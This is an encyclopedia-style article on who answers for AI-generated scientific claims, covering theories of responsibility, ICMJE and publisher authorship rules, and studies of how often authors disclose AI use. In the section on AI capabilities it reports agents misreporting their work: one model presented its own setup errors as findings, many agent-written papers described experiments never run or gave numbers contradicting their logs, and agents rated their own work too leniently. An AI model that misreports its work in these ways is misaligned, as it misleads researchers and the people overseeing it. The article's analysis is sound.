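# Human accountability for AI-generated scientific claims

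## What it means to answer for a scientific claim

Human accountability for AI-generated scientific claims is the problem of who answers for a scientific statement when an AI system did most of the work behind it. Science depends on claims that most readers never check, so journals, funders and courts have long attached a name to each one, such as an author, a grant holder or a licensed professional. That person answers questions about the work, corrects it if it turns out to be wrong, and takes the consequences if it was careless or dishonest. This worked fairly well when the named person had done the work or at least supervised someone who did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now search the literature, write and run analysis code, prove theorems and draft the paper, so the person who signs it may have done very little of the work.

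On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) on 372 mathematical problems, all describing results from an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two depended on. Fourteen more manuscripts were revised the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

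Suppose a mathematician spent that first day building on one of the three. She wants to know how the mistake got in, how much of the argument still holds, and whether neighbouring manuscripts share the flaw, but it is unclear whom she should ask. She cannot question the model that produced the argument, because it is internal to the company. The employees who ran it can explain how they did so, but they may not know the mathematics. The company posted the files and then took them down. The model, the employees and the company are each "responsible" in some sense.

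### Senses of "responsible"

In the loosest sense, being responsible for an error means causing it. Here the model did that, perhaps together with whoever worded the task. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind. A freezer that fails overnight is responsible in this sense for the spoiled samples inside it. Finding the cause helps prevent the next error, but it doesn't give the mathematician anyone to talk to.

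She is looking for answerability. The answerable person is the one she is entitled to ask "why do you believe this?" and from whom she is entitled to expect reasons. A rival who has read the manuscript closely might give her an excellent explanation but doesn't owe her one, whereas an author who ignores her email has let her down.

A person who is accountable for a scientific claim is open to questions, correction and penalties, such as a retraction notice, a ban from a journal, or the loss of a grant or a job. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm, and it can fall on someone who doesn't understand the work. For example, an insurer may have to pay for a faulty analysis even though nobody expects it to be able to explain the statistics.

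The philosopher Gary Watson, quoted in *Holding others responsible*, called responsibility "a triadic relationship", in which someone is responsible to others for something. Arguments about AI in science mostly concern who is responsible and tend to leave out to whom. A scientist owes reasons to other scientists, honest reports to a funder, and care to the patients whose doctors read the paper. The same person may be well placed to satisfy one of these parties but unable to satisfy another.

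David Shoemaker made some of these distinctions more finely in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which criticized a theory of T. M. Scanlon's that, on Shoemaker's reading, conflated attributability with answerability and neglected accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their character or commitments, as a string of sloppy papers reflects on their author as a sloppy researcher. Someone is answerable for an act when it rests on their own judgement about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask why they did this and not that. Someone is accountable for an act when other people may fittingly resent it, which presupposes that that person could have taken those people's interests seriously. Shoemaker (2015) later gave each type its own set of required capacities, starting from cases such as dementia, clinical depression and psychopathy, where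 people seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

Shoemaker was writing about people, and his account fits journals and software only loosely. Much of accountability in research is the routine work of issuing corrections, which has little to do with resentment. Still, his idea that one type of responsibility can exist without the others is useful. An AI system will state reasons on request and may even have something like stable habits, but it is much harder to see what anyone would achieve by resenting it.

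Angela Smith (2012) disagreed with this division in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She defended a single account of responsibility, on which being responsible for something means being open to the demand to justify it. If a researcher signs an AI-written paper containing a result they could never justify, Smith's view makes it hard to say that they are responsible for the result itself, though they can certainly answer for the decision to sign. Shoemaker's view leaves more room to hold them accountable for the result.

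### Three levels of AI involvement

How badly the senses come apart depends on how much of the work the system did, and it helps to separate three levels.

At the level of language help, the researcher did the research and wrote a draft, and the system translated or polished it. This is common. Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* (2026), an edited record of a panel on AI and publishing, cites a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated that language models may have processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. The estimate is based on shifts in vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how heavy the editing was. The author can still give reasons for everything in the paper, provided they read the polished version, because a model can change a claim while editing the style, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces".

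A researcher who delegates analysis or literature work sets the question but hands over part of the work of answering it, such as the search for earlier studies, the statistics or the code. The researcher knows why the question matters and could in principle redo the delegated part, but might not notice a mistake in it. Dorota Dobija, an accounting professor and journal editor who spoke on the Kozminski panel, pointed out that an automated literature review may miss the newest studies or those behind a paywall, and that a doctoral student with no prior knowledge of the field may not notice the omissions.

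Then there are results that an AI system generated almost entirely. A person supplies a goal, and the system finds the approach, carries it out and writes it up. OpenAI's October manuscripts are examples. Such papers contain "AI-generated claims", which are scientific statements whose content or support came mainly from an AI system, regardless of who signed them. Some delegated work also produces AI-generated claims, if the conclusion depends mainly on analysis that the system ran.

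These levels describe papers, whereas *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) classifies the machines. Ross King's team built Adam, a robot that in the 2000s found new facts about yeast genes through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. His survey ranges from assistants under close human direction, through agentic systems (programs that plan and carry out many steps of computational research) and self-driving laboratories, to the full "AI Scientist" that also revises its theories in light of results. The two scales do not match neatly, because a researcher can use the same agentic system to correct punctuation or to run a whole study.

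A reader also cannot tell the level of AI assistance from the finished text. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in scientific research*, base part of their argument on the difficulty of distinguishing AI-assisted work from unassisted work. They compare editors and hiring committees to buyers in a market where only the seller knows the quality of the goods. They add that if nobody can reconstruct how an AI output was produced, nobody can verify that the insight came from a traceable and reproducible process.

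### What AI systems can do unaided

By late 2026, AI systems could do enough research work, though very unevenly, to make fully AI-generated research more than a curiosity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks from its own staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a wide spread between kinds of work, with a rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may reflect better choices of task as well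 as better agents.

The research group Epoch AI set a stricter test, grading models by hand on tasks from its own working week against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard. In the previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models'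 abilities. Anyone reading only the write-up would have learned something false, and would have needed a person who knew the setup to correct it.

AI agents do worse at writing whole papers than at individual tasks. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own logs. Six of the nine agents produced no paper that passed this check. The marking was strict, since a paper failed if it failed on any one item. The marker was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best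 performer, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. Even with a generous allowance for marking errors, a reader would have been unwise to rely on one of these papers without checking it.

### The argument for a human

Journals and funders mostly take it for granted that a human must answer for AI-generated claims. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Other people rely on published scientific claims without redoing the work.
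2. Such reliance needs someone who can explain the claim, correct it if it is wrong, and bear a penalty if it was careless or dishonest.
3. Present AI systems cannot fill that role.
4. So a person must.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. The mathematician with the broken preprint and any doctor who reads a trial summary are both examples.

The premise that someone must answer for a claim is more open to challenge, because people routinely rely on things that can't be held accountable, such as thermometers. But a manufacturer stands behind the thermometer, its errors are of a few familiar kinds, and a second thermometer costs little. When checking is that easy, people can rely on a result without an author. Mathematics comes closest to this in research, since a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language, although someone still has to vouch that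 the formal statement matches the theorem in the title. Readers have no such check for a clinical trial or a plasma simulation, and there the premise looks right. Science also already asks this of people. *AICID* (2026), a proposal to give AI systems author identifiers, lists the same duties to stand behind claims, correct errors and accept the consequences of misconduct. It objects that nobody knows who has these duties when an AI system is the main contributor.

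AI systems may be able to fill some parts of this role but not others. They can explain their work to some extent, but a fluent explanation need not be a record of what happened, and agents that report experiments they never ran cannot be relied on to describe their own methods. Reviewers also found that agents had judged themselves too leniently in 58 of 64 self-assessments from the *Into the Unknown* tests, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). All this may improve quickly, but, as King points out, nobody can dismiss an AI system, take away its licence or send it to prison. To judge someone morally responsible is to credit them with certain powers and capacities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Philosophers can argue about whether a machine might have them, but the premise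 here rests only on the fact that no journal, university or court has a way to penalise a model. That would be true even of a system that never erred, so this part of the argument does not weaken as OpenAI's success rates climb.

The final step of the argument is shaky. The conclusion that a person must answer for a scientific claim follows only if persons and AI systems are the only candidates, but companies are candidates too. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts as a company, and it can issue corrections, lose its reputation and be sued. However, a company can understand a proof only through somebody who works there. The premises also allow the role to be divided, with one party explaining, another correcting and another paying.

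*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI agents do not fundamentally change accountability in research, and that most questions of liability would "map naturally onto current practice", because the agents will work within established institutions and under oversight. It identifies volume as the problem, since more AI output will need more human experts to deal with it. That account fits a university laboratory with a careful head, but it fits less well when a company puts hundreds of manuscripts online in one day.

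### Which person, and how much they must understand

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish who must answer for a claim. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, the individual, group or company that created the system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), which covers German research on the universe and matter, assigns reputational and legal liability to a responsible person who must ensure that colleagues use AI tools correctly and securely. Anna Morgan-Thomas, a management professor at the University of Glasgow who sat on the Kozminski University panel, places responsibility on the authors, who in her view must be able to explain, justify, reconstruct and revise every claim that AI helped to shape.

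A chemist might buy access to a commercial agent and publish what it finds. The agent's maker never saw the data, and the head of the laboratory may have only approved the purchase. The chemist signed the paper but may not be able to follow the analysis. Journals' authorship rules identify the chemist as the person who must answer for the claim, but the four numbered steps do not.

The steps also don't specify how much the chemist has to understand. A low standard would require only using the tool correctly, which someone could do without understanding the result at all. Morgan-Thomas sets a high standard, under which an author who cannot say where a conclusion came from, or revise it under scrutiny, should not sign. The ability she requires can be called authorial warrant, and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody suitable is left to hold responsible. The risk of a low standard,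 as King notes, is that a nominal approver can create an illusion of accountability. But no single person could have understood 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in the way Morgan-Thomas requires, and a rule that one person must do so would have held back the sound results along with the sign error.

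## How authorship rules make people responsible for AI output

Journals make people responsible for a paper by asking those who submit it to put their names on it. The researchers decide among themselves who qualifies as an author, and each author then approves the final text and accepts the journal's terms. If a reader later finds an error, the editor can write to the authors, who have already agreed to help resolve it. The journal needs this agreement because it can correct or retract a paper but can't make anyone hand over their notebooks. It relies on the authors and their employers to find out what went wrong.

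The best-known terms come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors must meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to planning the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content.
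3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed "to be accountable for all aspects of the work in ensuring that" any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

The chemist who bought access to a commercial agent and published what it found can qualify as an author under the ICMJE criteria without having done any of the analysis, or being able to do it. Choosing the question probably meets the first criterion. Revising the agent's draft meets the second if the chemist examined its ideas and not just its wording. The other two, approving the final version and agreeing to be accountable for the work, require only a signature. The head of the laboratory, who only approved the purchase, does not qualify, because the ICMJE excludes people who contributed only funding or general supervision.

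If the chemist had typed only a one-line goal, probably no one would meet the first criterion. The ICMJE has no provision for such a paper. It bars the agent from authorship and holds humans responsible for what they submit, but the humans submitting this paper might not qualify as its authors. Editors are unlikely to notice, since the ICMJE lets the authors decide who qualifies and sends disputes to their institutions.

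### Everything, or only a part

The ICMJE added the fourth criterion in 2013 because some authors, when asked about possible misconduct in their own papers, had denied responsibility by saying they took no part in that portion of the work (ICMJE, 2013). BioMed Central had met the same problem, with co-authors often claiming not to know about each other's conduct (*Who should be an author?*, 2013). The criterion also rules out blaming an AI model, which is a new version of the same excuse.

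The criterion rules out this excuse, but it is less clear about what each author is accountable for. Suppose the chemist's agent wrongly discarded a third of the measurements, and a coauthor prepared the samples but never used the agent. If the coauthor is "accountable for all aspects of the work", both are equally accountable for the mistake. But the criterion could also mean that authors are accountable for "ensuring that" questions about the work get an answer. The coauthor would then have to press for an investigation and support a correction, but only the chemist would be accountable for the mistake itself. Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson argued in *Revise the ICMJE Recommendations regarding authorship responsibility!* (2018) that the criterion needs rewriting because it is unclear about misconduct, the problem that prompted it. They found three possible interpretations, according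 to The Ethics Blog (2018).

The second reading better fits the rest of the ICMJE's text, which also says that authors should be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which parts. This requirement would have little point if everyone were equally responsible for everything. The Council of Science Editors, in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, prefers a wording by Marcia McNutt and colleagues that makes the division explicit. Under that wording, authors are accountable for their own contributions and must see that questions about any other part get resolved. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes much of the research in computer science, requires every author to take full responsibility for all the content but adds that "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable" (ACM, 2023). ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains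 this to mean that penalties for misconduct may differ according to what each author did.

Dividing a paper up this way works only if a person is responsible for every part that AI produced. Journals can ask for those people to be named. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, for example, provides for a statement at the end of each paper listing who did what. But if the chemist and the colleague both used the agent and neither checked its statistics, nobody can honestly be named as responsible for them. The ICMJE also expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. AI makes that confidence harder to justify, because even an honest chemist can pass on an agent's mistake.

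A single person, such as the corresponding author, could answer for the whole paper instead. The ICMJE expects the corresponding author to handle the submission and to stay available after publication for criticism and requests for data. These duties make that person the main contact but don't give them a larger share of the blame, and the ICMJE advises editors to copy all the other authors on correspondence.

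A guarantor is a contributor who accepts accountability for the entire paper. Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed the role in 1997 for people who had organised a project and double-checked it. Some medical journals adopted it, though editors disagreed early on about whether a guarantor had to double-check everything. The ICMJE's four authorship criteria do not require one. A guarantor would be useful for AI-assisted work because readers would know whom to ask, but one who has not checked the AI agent's analysis can only promise to look into problems later.

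### The ICMJE's January 2026 revision

In January, the ICMJE (2026) announced a new Section V on AI in publishing. The part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, largely restates existing ICMJE rules. Under these rules, authors should carefully review and edit AI output, be able to assert that none of it is plagiarised, and not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. They should also disclose their use of AI, and concealing it may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

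Section V also gives duties to people who are not authors. Under the ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission first, keep the manuscript confidential, and make sure that anything AI adds to their review is valid. Under the ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, editors should question authors about AI and watch for those who don't disclose using it. Editors are also responsible for the accuracy of extras that a journal produces with AI, such as a podcast or a patient summary that overstates how well a drug worked in a trial.

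The passage on data may matter more for AI-generated claims than much of Section V, although it does not mention AI. In its annotated text, the ICMJE (2026) recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Contracts for sponsored research should guarantee access, and editors may ask which authors had it. Someone with the data can rerun an AI agent's analysis or give the data to a statistician, whereas someone with only the agent's write-up has to trust it. Still, the ICMJE does not require most authors to review the data.

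### Where the publishers differ

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals in all fields, holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". The main publishers agree, and none accepts an AI system as an author. They disagree about what researchers may use AI for and what they must declare.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026). Polishing language or cleaning data is green (permitted). Finding patterns in data or recommending statistical tests is amber (requires human verification and disclosure). Fabricating results or delegating peer review to a model is red (prohibited). Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, describes the *Science* journals' rules for each use in its guide *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*. ACM changed its rules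 in 2026. SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new wording in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*.

| Rules | AI in the research or argument | AI-made images | Copy-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Depends on the context of the work; disclose | Describe figure generation in the methods | Grammar help generally acceptable; disclose writing help |
| COPE | Disclose | Disclose | No separate rule |
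| *Nature* (*Springer Nature journal policies*) | Human oversight and disclosure | Generally barred | Declare |
| *Science* (Manusights) | Declare in the methods or acknowledgements | Illustrations barred without the editors' permission | No declaration |
| ACM (SIGCSE TS) | Describe in the methods | Describe in the methods if relevant to the conclusions | No declaration |

AAAS and Springer Nature have moved in opposite directions on whether authors must declare AI copy-editing. In January 2023 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of AAAS's *Science* journals, wrote that authors could not use AI-generated text at all. That November, according to AAAS slides, the journals began to allow it if authors declared the AI version and the prompt. They now ask for no declaration when AI only makes the language clearer. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, used to exempt such copy-editing, but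 its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* now tells authors to declare it.

Publishers' differences over AI-generated images have less to do with accountability. Springer Nature cites copyright law and publication ethics as the reasons for its near-ban, and an author could take responsibility for a generated diagram as easily as for a generated paragraph.

The rules are harder to apply to a result that came almost entirely from an AI system. Springer Nature's position is unclear. Its red category includes generating conclusions with AI and "presenting them as human-derived", and using AI for core reasoning "without disclosure", which suggests that authors could do both if they were open about it. But one of its core principles is that AI must not determine conclusions at all. ACM's older guidance required that a paper not be "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities",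 but the 2026 wording that SIGCSE TS quotes has no such limit. Crawford, Purvis and colleagues (2026) announced a stricter rule for their education journal in *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. AI may not generate a paper's substantive contribution, such as its central argument or its main interpretation of the results, even with disclosure. They reason that readers can trace a scholar's ideas back to that scholar's expertise and assumptions, but cannot do this for ideas that came solely from a tool.

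### The reason for excluding AI authors

The official reason for barring AI from authorship is that authors must take responsibility for a paper and AI systems cannot. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

Publishers do not apply this reason consistently to people. ACM lets researchers who die before publication appear as co-authors, with the permission of their estate or next of kin. These co-authors can't answer a reader's question or serve a publication ban. They were answerable while they did the work, and living co-authors usually remain, but an author does not always have to be able to take responsibility once the paper is published.

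COPE's legal argument is weaker. A company is a legal entity that can own copyright and declare its interests, but ACM does not accept companies or any other group as authors because it wants to hold individuals accountable. The ICMJE allows a group name on a paper only if the group also identifies the members who take responsibility as authors. Legal status is therefore not enough for authorship. Even if AI systems had it, they would not meet ACM's requirement that an author be an "identifiable human being".

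The reason is stronger if "cannot take responsibility" means that nobody can penalise an AI system or require it to correct its work later. Understanding the work is a poor test of responsibility, since many human co-authors could not explain every part of their own papers, especially in collaborations of thousands. The reason also does not settle who deserves credit, which is part of the dispute over AI-generated proofs.

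The ICMJE reasons that chatbots cannot be responsible and "therefore, humans are responsible" for any submission that involved AI. This inference, which is also the last step of the general argument for a human, is shaky because a chemist may be no more able than a machine to answer for an analysis. Journals in effect make humans accountable by refusing papers from anyone who won't agree to be, but agreeing doesn't give people the understanding they need to answer well for the work.

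### How much checking is enough

None of these bodies tells authors how much checking they must do. The ICMJE asks them to "carefully review and edit" AI output. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* asks them to verify that the output is accurate, comprehensive and impartial. Springer Nature recommends cross-checking AI's statistical suggestions with other tools or an expert. The chemist would not learn from this guidance whether to rerun the agent's code, or whether a second AI system may do the cross-checking. SIGCSE TS does set one clear minimum by making hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper without review, though a paper can cite only real works and still be wrong throughout.

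The ICMJE also mixes two standards. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans responsible for "ensuring the accuracy" of AI-assisted content, which they fail to do if any error remains. "Carefully review" is a standard of effort, which an author can meet and still miss an error. ACM goes by the result, holding all named authors accountable for problematic content regardless of its source. Scientists have traditionally excused honest errors while expecting authors to correct them. It would make sense to treat AI output the same way, so that authors would have to correct any error but would deserve blame only if they had checked too little. That again requires some idea of how much checking is enough.

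In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a general co-chair of an ACM conference defends judging work by its result and argues that authors can no more blame a language model than they can blame Python or Excel. An AI system wrote most of the post, and the co-chair took "full responsibility" for it after about an hour's work, including proofreading. Writing it by hand would have taken a day or more. An hour is probably enough for an opinion piece by someone who knows the subject. The comparison with Python is weaker for research, as the co-chair partly concedes. Researchers trust such software because it is mature and well tested, while AI research agents are "not yet there", and researchers who fully automate a study may not know in detail how AI was used. The co-chair's remedy is to keep logs of prompts, failed runs and discarded results. Such logs would have shown the chemist which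 measurements the agent threw out if someone had read them.

In January 2026, Thorp wrote that using AI to catch errors in papers requires "more human effort, not less", because people have to assess what the tools report (Phelan, 2026, *First Editorial of 2026*). Thorp was describing a small family of journals that can manage the extra work. An author who turned to AI to save time has an incentive to skip that work.

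## Disclosure of AI use and how far authors comply

An editor who receives the chemist's paper cannot tell from the text that an AI agent did the analysis. If the chemist mentions it, the editor can choose a reviewer who knows how such agents go wrong and can ask which measurements the agent threw out. If not, the paper will probably get the same review as any other. Journals therefore ask authors for a disclosure, a statement that they used AI and how they used it.

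Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give four purposes for disclosure: to make clear which work the authors did themselves, to help other researchers evaluate and reproduce the study, to leave a record for anyone who later investigates a problem, and to promote trust. An investigator would want to know exactly what the agent did, while most readers only want to know whether AI could have affected the result. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that authors tell editors about every use, and tell readers only about uses that could influence the science. Disclosure can also make readers trust a paper less, which conflicts with the fourth purpose.

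### Which uses to disclose

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini sorted AI use into cases where disclosure should be mandatory, optional or unnecessary. According to their abstract, which Price (2025) reprinted in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, disclosure should be mandatory only when the use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when researchers employ AI directly for a specific purpose. It is substantial when the AI does at least one of the following:

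- makes decisions that directly affect the results
- generates content, data or images
- analyses content, data or images.

A chemist whose AI agent decided what data to discard and then analysed the rest clearly has to disclose it. Disclosure seems unnecessary for a researcher who glances at an AI summary that appeared unrequested in search results, since that use was not intentional. Using AI to correct the grammar of a finished draft fits best under optional disclosure. A chatbot's rewrite of a clumsy paragraph is harder to classify, because at some point rewriting text becomes generating it.

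Hosseini's papers show how hard it is to distinguish using AI for help with writing from using it to write text. In *Disclosing Generative AI Use for Writing Assistance Should Be Voluntary*, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave up their earlier view that authors must disclose help with writing, and called mandatory disclosure unnecessary and counterproductive. But Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock include writing text among the uses that authors should disclose. Both positions can be right only if authors can make this distinction.

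Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* recommends that authors declare all AI use. That rule is clear, but word processors and search engines now have AI built in, so nearly every paper would carry a declaration. Editors would have to pick out the few that matter.

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a July consultation draft by Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), proposes that authors disclose a use of AI if a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. This test covers decisions that authors delegated to AI and checked afterwards, as well as small uses that add up, but generally not spellchecking or polishing. It seems the best of these thresholds because it is based on the purpose of disclosure. What authors need to disclose will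 still vary by field, and Weaver and colleagues note that philosophers may regard language editing as substantive.

Researchers' opinions do not fully match any of these rules. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, but writing or editing code scored 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the author supervised it closely. A list of tasks therefore cannot settle what authors should disclose, but a rule based on supervision would rely on authors to judge how well they had supervised the AI.

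### How many authors disclose

The largest study of compliance found that hardly any authors disclosed AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2026) examined the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy, and almost all of these policies allowed AI but required disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full texts of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards for statements that the authors had used AI in writing, and found 76, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

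He and Bu estimated actual AI use from the adjectives in abstracts. Language models use some words much more often than people do, so a mix of human and AI-written abstracts will have word frequencies between the two. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 10 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 2.8 of every 1,000 abstracts published in some month, about 20% of that month's text came from AI, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Their method finds the AI share that best fits the frequencies of all the adjectives together. Three other detection methods gave similar trends. In early 2025 the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which puts it at around 17%.

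Fewer than 39 out of 40 authors who used AI may have broken a rule. The method estimates a share for a whole group of papers and cannot distinguish drafting from light polishing, which some journals exempt from disclosure. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some papers may be older than the policy.

He and Bu found that AI use grew about as fast in journals with policies as in journals without them, and concluded that the policies had failed to restrain it. But a rule that allows AI as long as authors declare it gives them little reason to use it less. Disclosure would be a fairer test of the policies. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference. This is weak evidence, because 76 papers is a small sample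 and journals differ in size.

The way a publisher asks for disclosure seems to affect how often authors disclose. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, checked 12,866 full texts from engineering journals, including some behind paywalls. The share in which authors disclosed AI help with writing rose from zero before 2023 to 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. In 2025 it was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, but 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society. These articles come from the same broad field and the same year, so neither can explain much of the difference. Cokyasar suggests that He and Bu found so few disclosures partly because their mostly open-access sample left out many Elsevier articles.

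Two groups of medical journals, the BMJ Group and the JAMA Network, ask every author about AI use at submission. The BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) disclosed AI use between then and November 2024. The JAMA Network has asked since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that about 3.3% of manuscripts at 13 of its journals disclosed AI use, with the rate rising from 1.7% to 6.0% over the study.

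EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026) compares the BMJ figure with earlier estimates that 28% to 76% of researchers use AI. The gap between disclosure and use is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite covered any use of AI by researchers. Someone who used a chatbot for last year's grant application but wrote this year's paper alone would count as a user in such a survey and have nothing to disclose to the BMJ.

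In a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, 17% of the mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% had not done so but would be willing to (cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*). Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026), in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers had never disclosed their AI use when publishing.

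Disclosure is far more common at computer science conferences than in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a conference on machine learning. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that only 15 of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* included a disclosure that a language model was used for writing.

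| Study | Papers | Period | Where authors disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published, many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published, medicine | January 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 medical journals | From 2023 | Required questions | 3.3% |
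| Cokyasar | Sample of published engineering articles | 2025 | Anywhere outside the references | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, medicine | April to November 2024 | Required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted, EMNLP | 2025 | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submitted, ICLR | 2026 conference | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

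These studies differ in several ways. The lowest disclosure rates come from published papers, including some from 2022 or 2023, when few authors used AI or knew of any rule about disclosing it. Disclosures made on a submission form don't always appear in the published article. At the JAMA journals, manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review were more likely to include a disclosure than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision, so published papers would have a lower disclosure rate than submissions even if every author had been honest.

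A required question about AI use helps, but it cannot explain the whole range of disclosure rates, since the BMJ and JAMA journals ask one and still get single-digit rates. The conference papers are more recent, and their authors work on or with these models every day, so they probably use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it. No study separates these effects. The studies also don't establish how many authors should have disclosed AI use, so even 64% could be good or poor compliance.

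### What the statements contain

Most disclosures concern help with writing, which is among the least worrying uses of AI. Among the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% writing or editing code, and 2.1% generating synthetic data. At the BMJ journals, 87% of disclosing authors said they had used AI to improve their writing and 3.1% to collect or analyse data. Perhaps researchers mainly use AI this way, or perhaps language help is just the easiest use to admit. Either way, the compliance figures provide little information about AI-generated claims, where readers have most reason to ask who checked the work.

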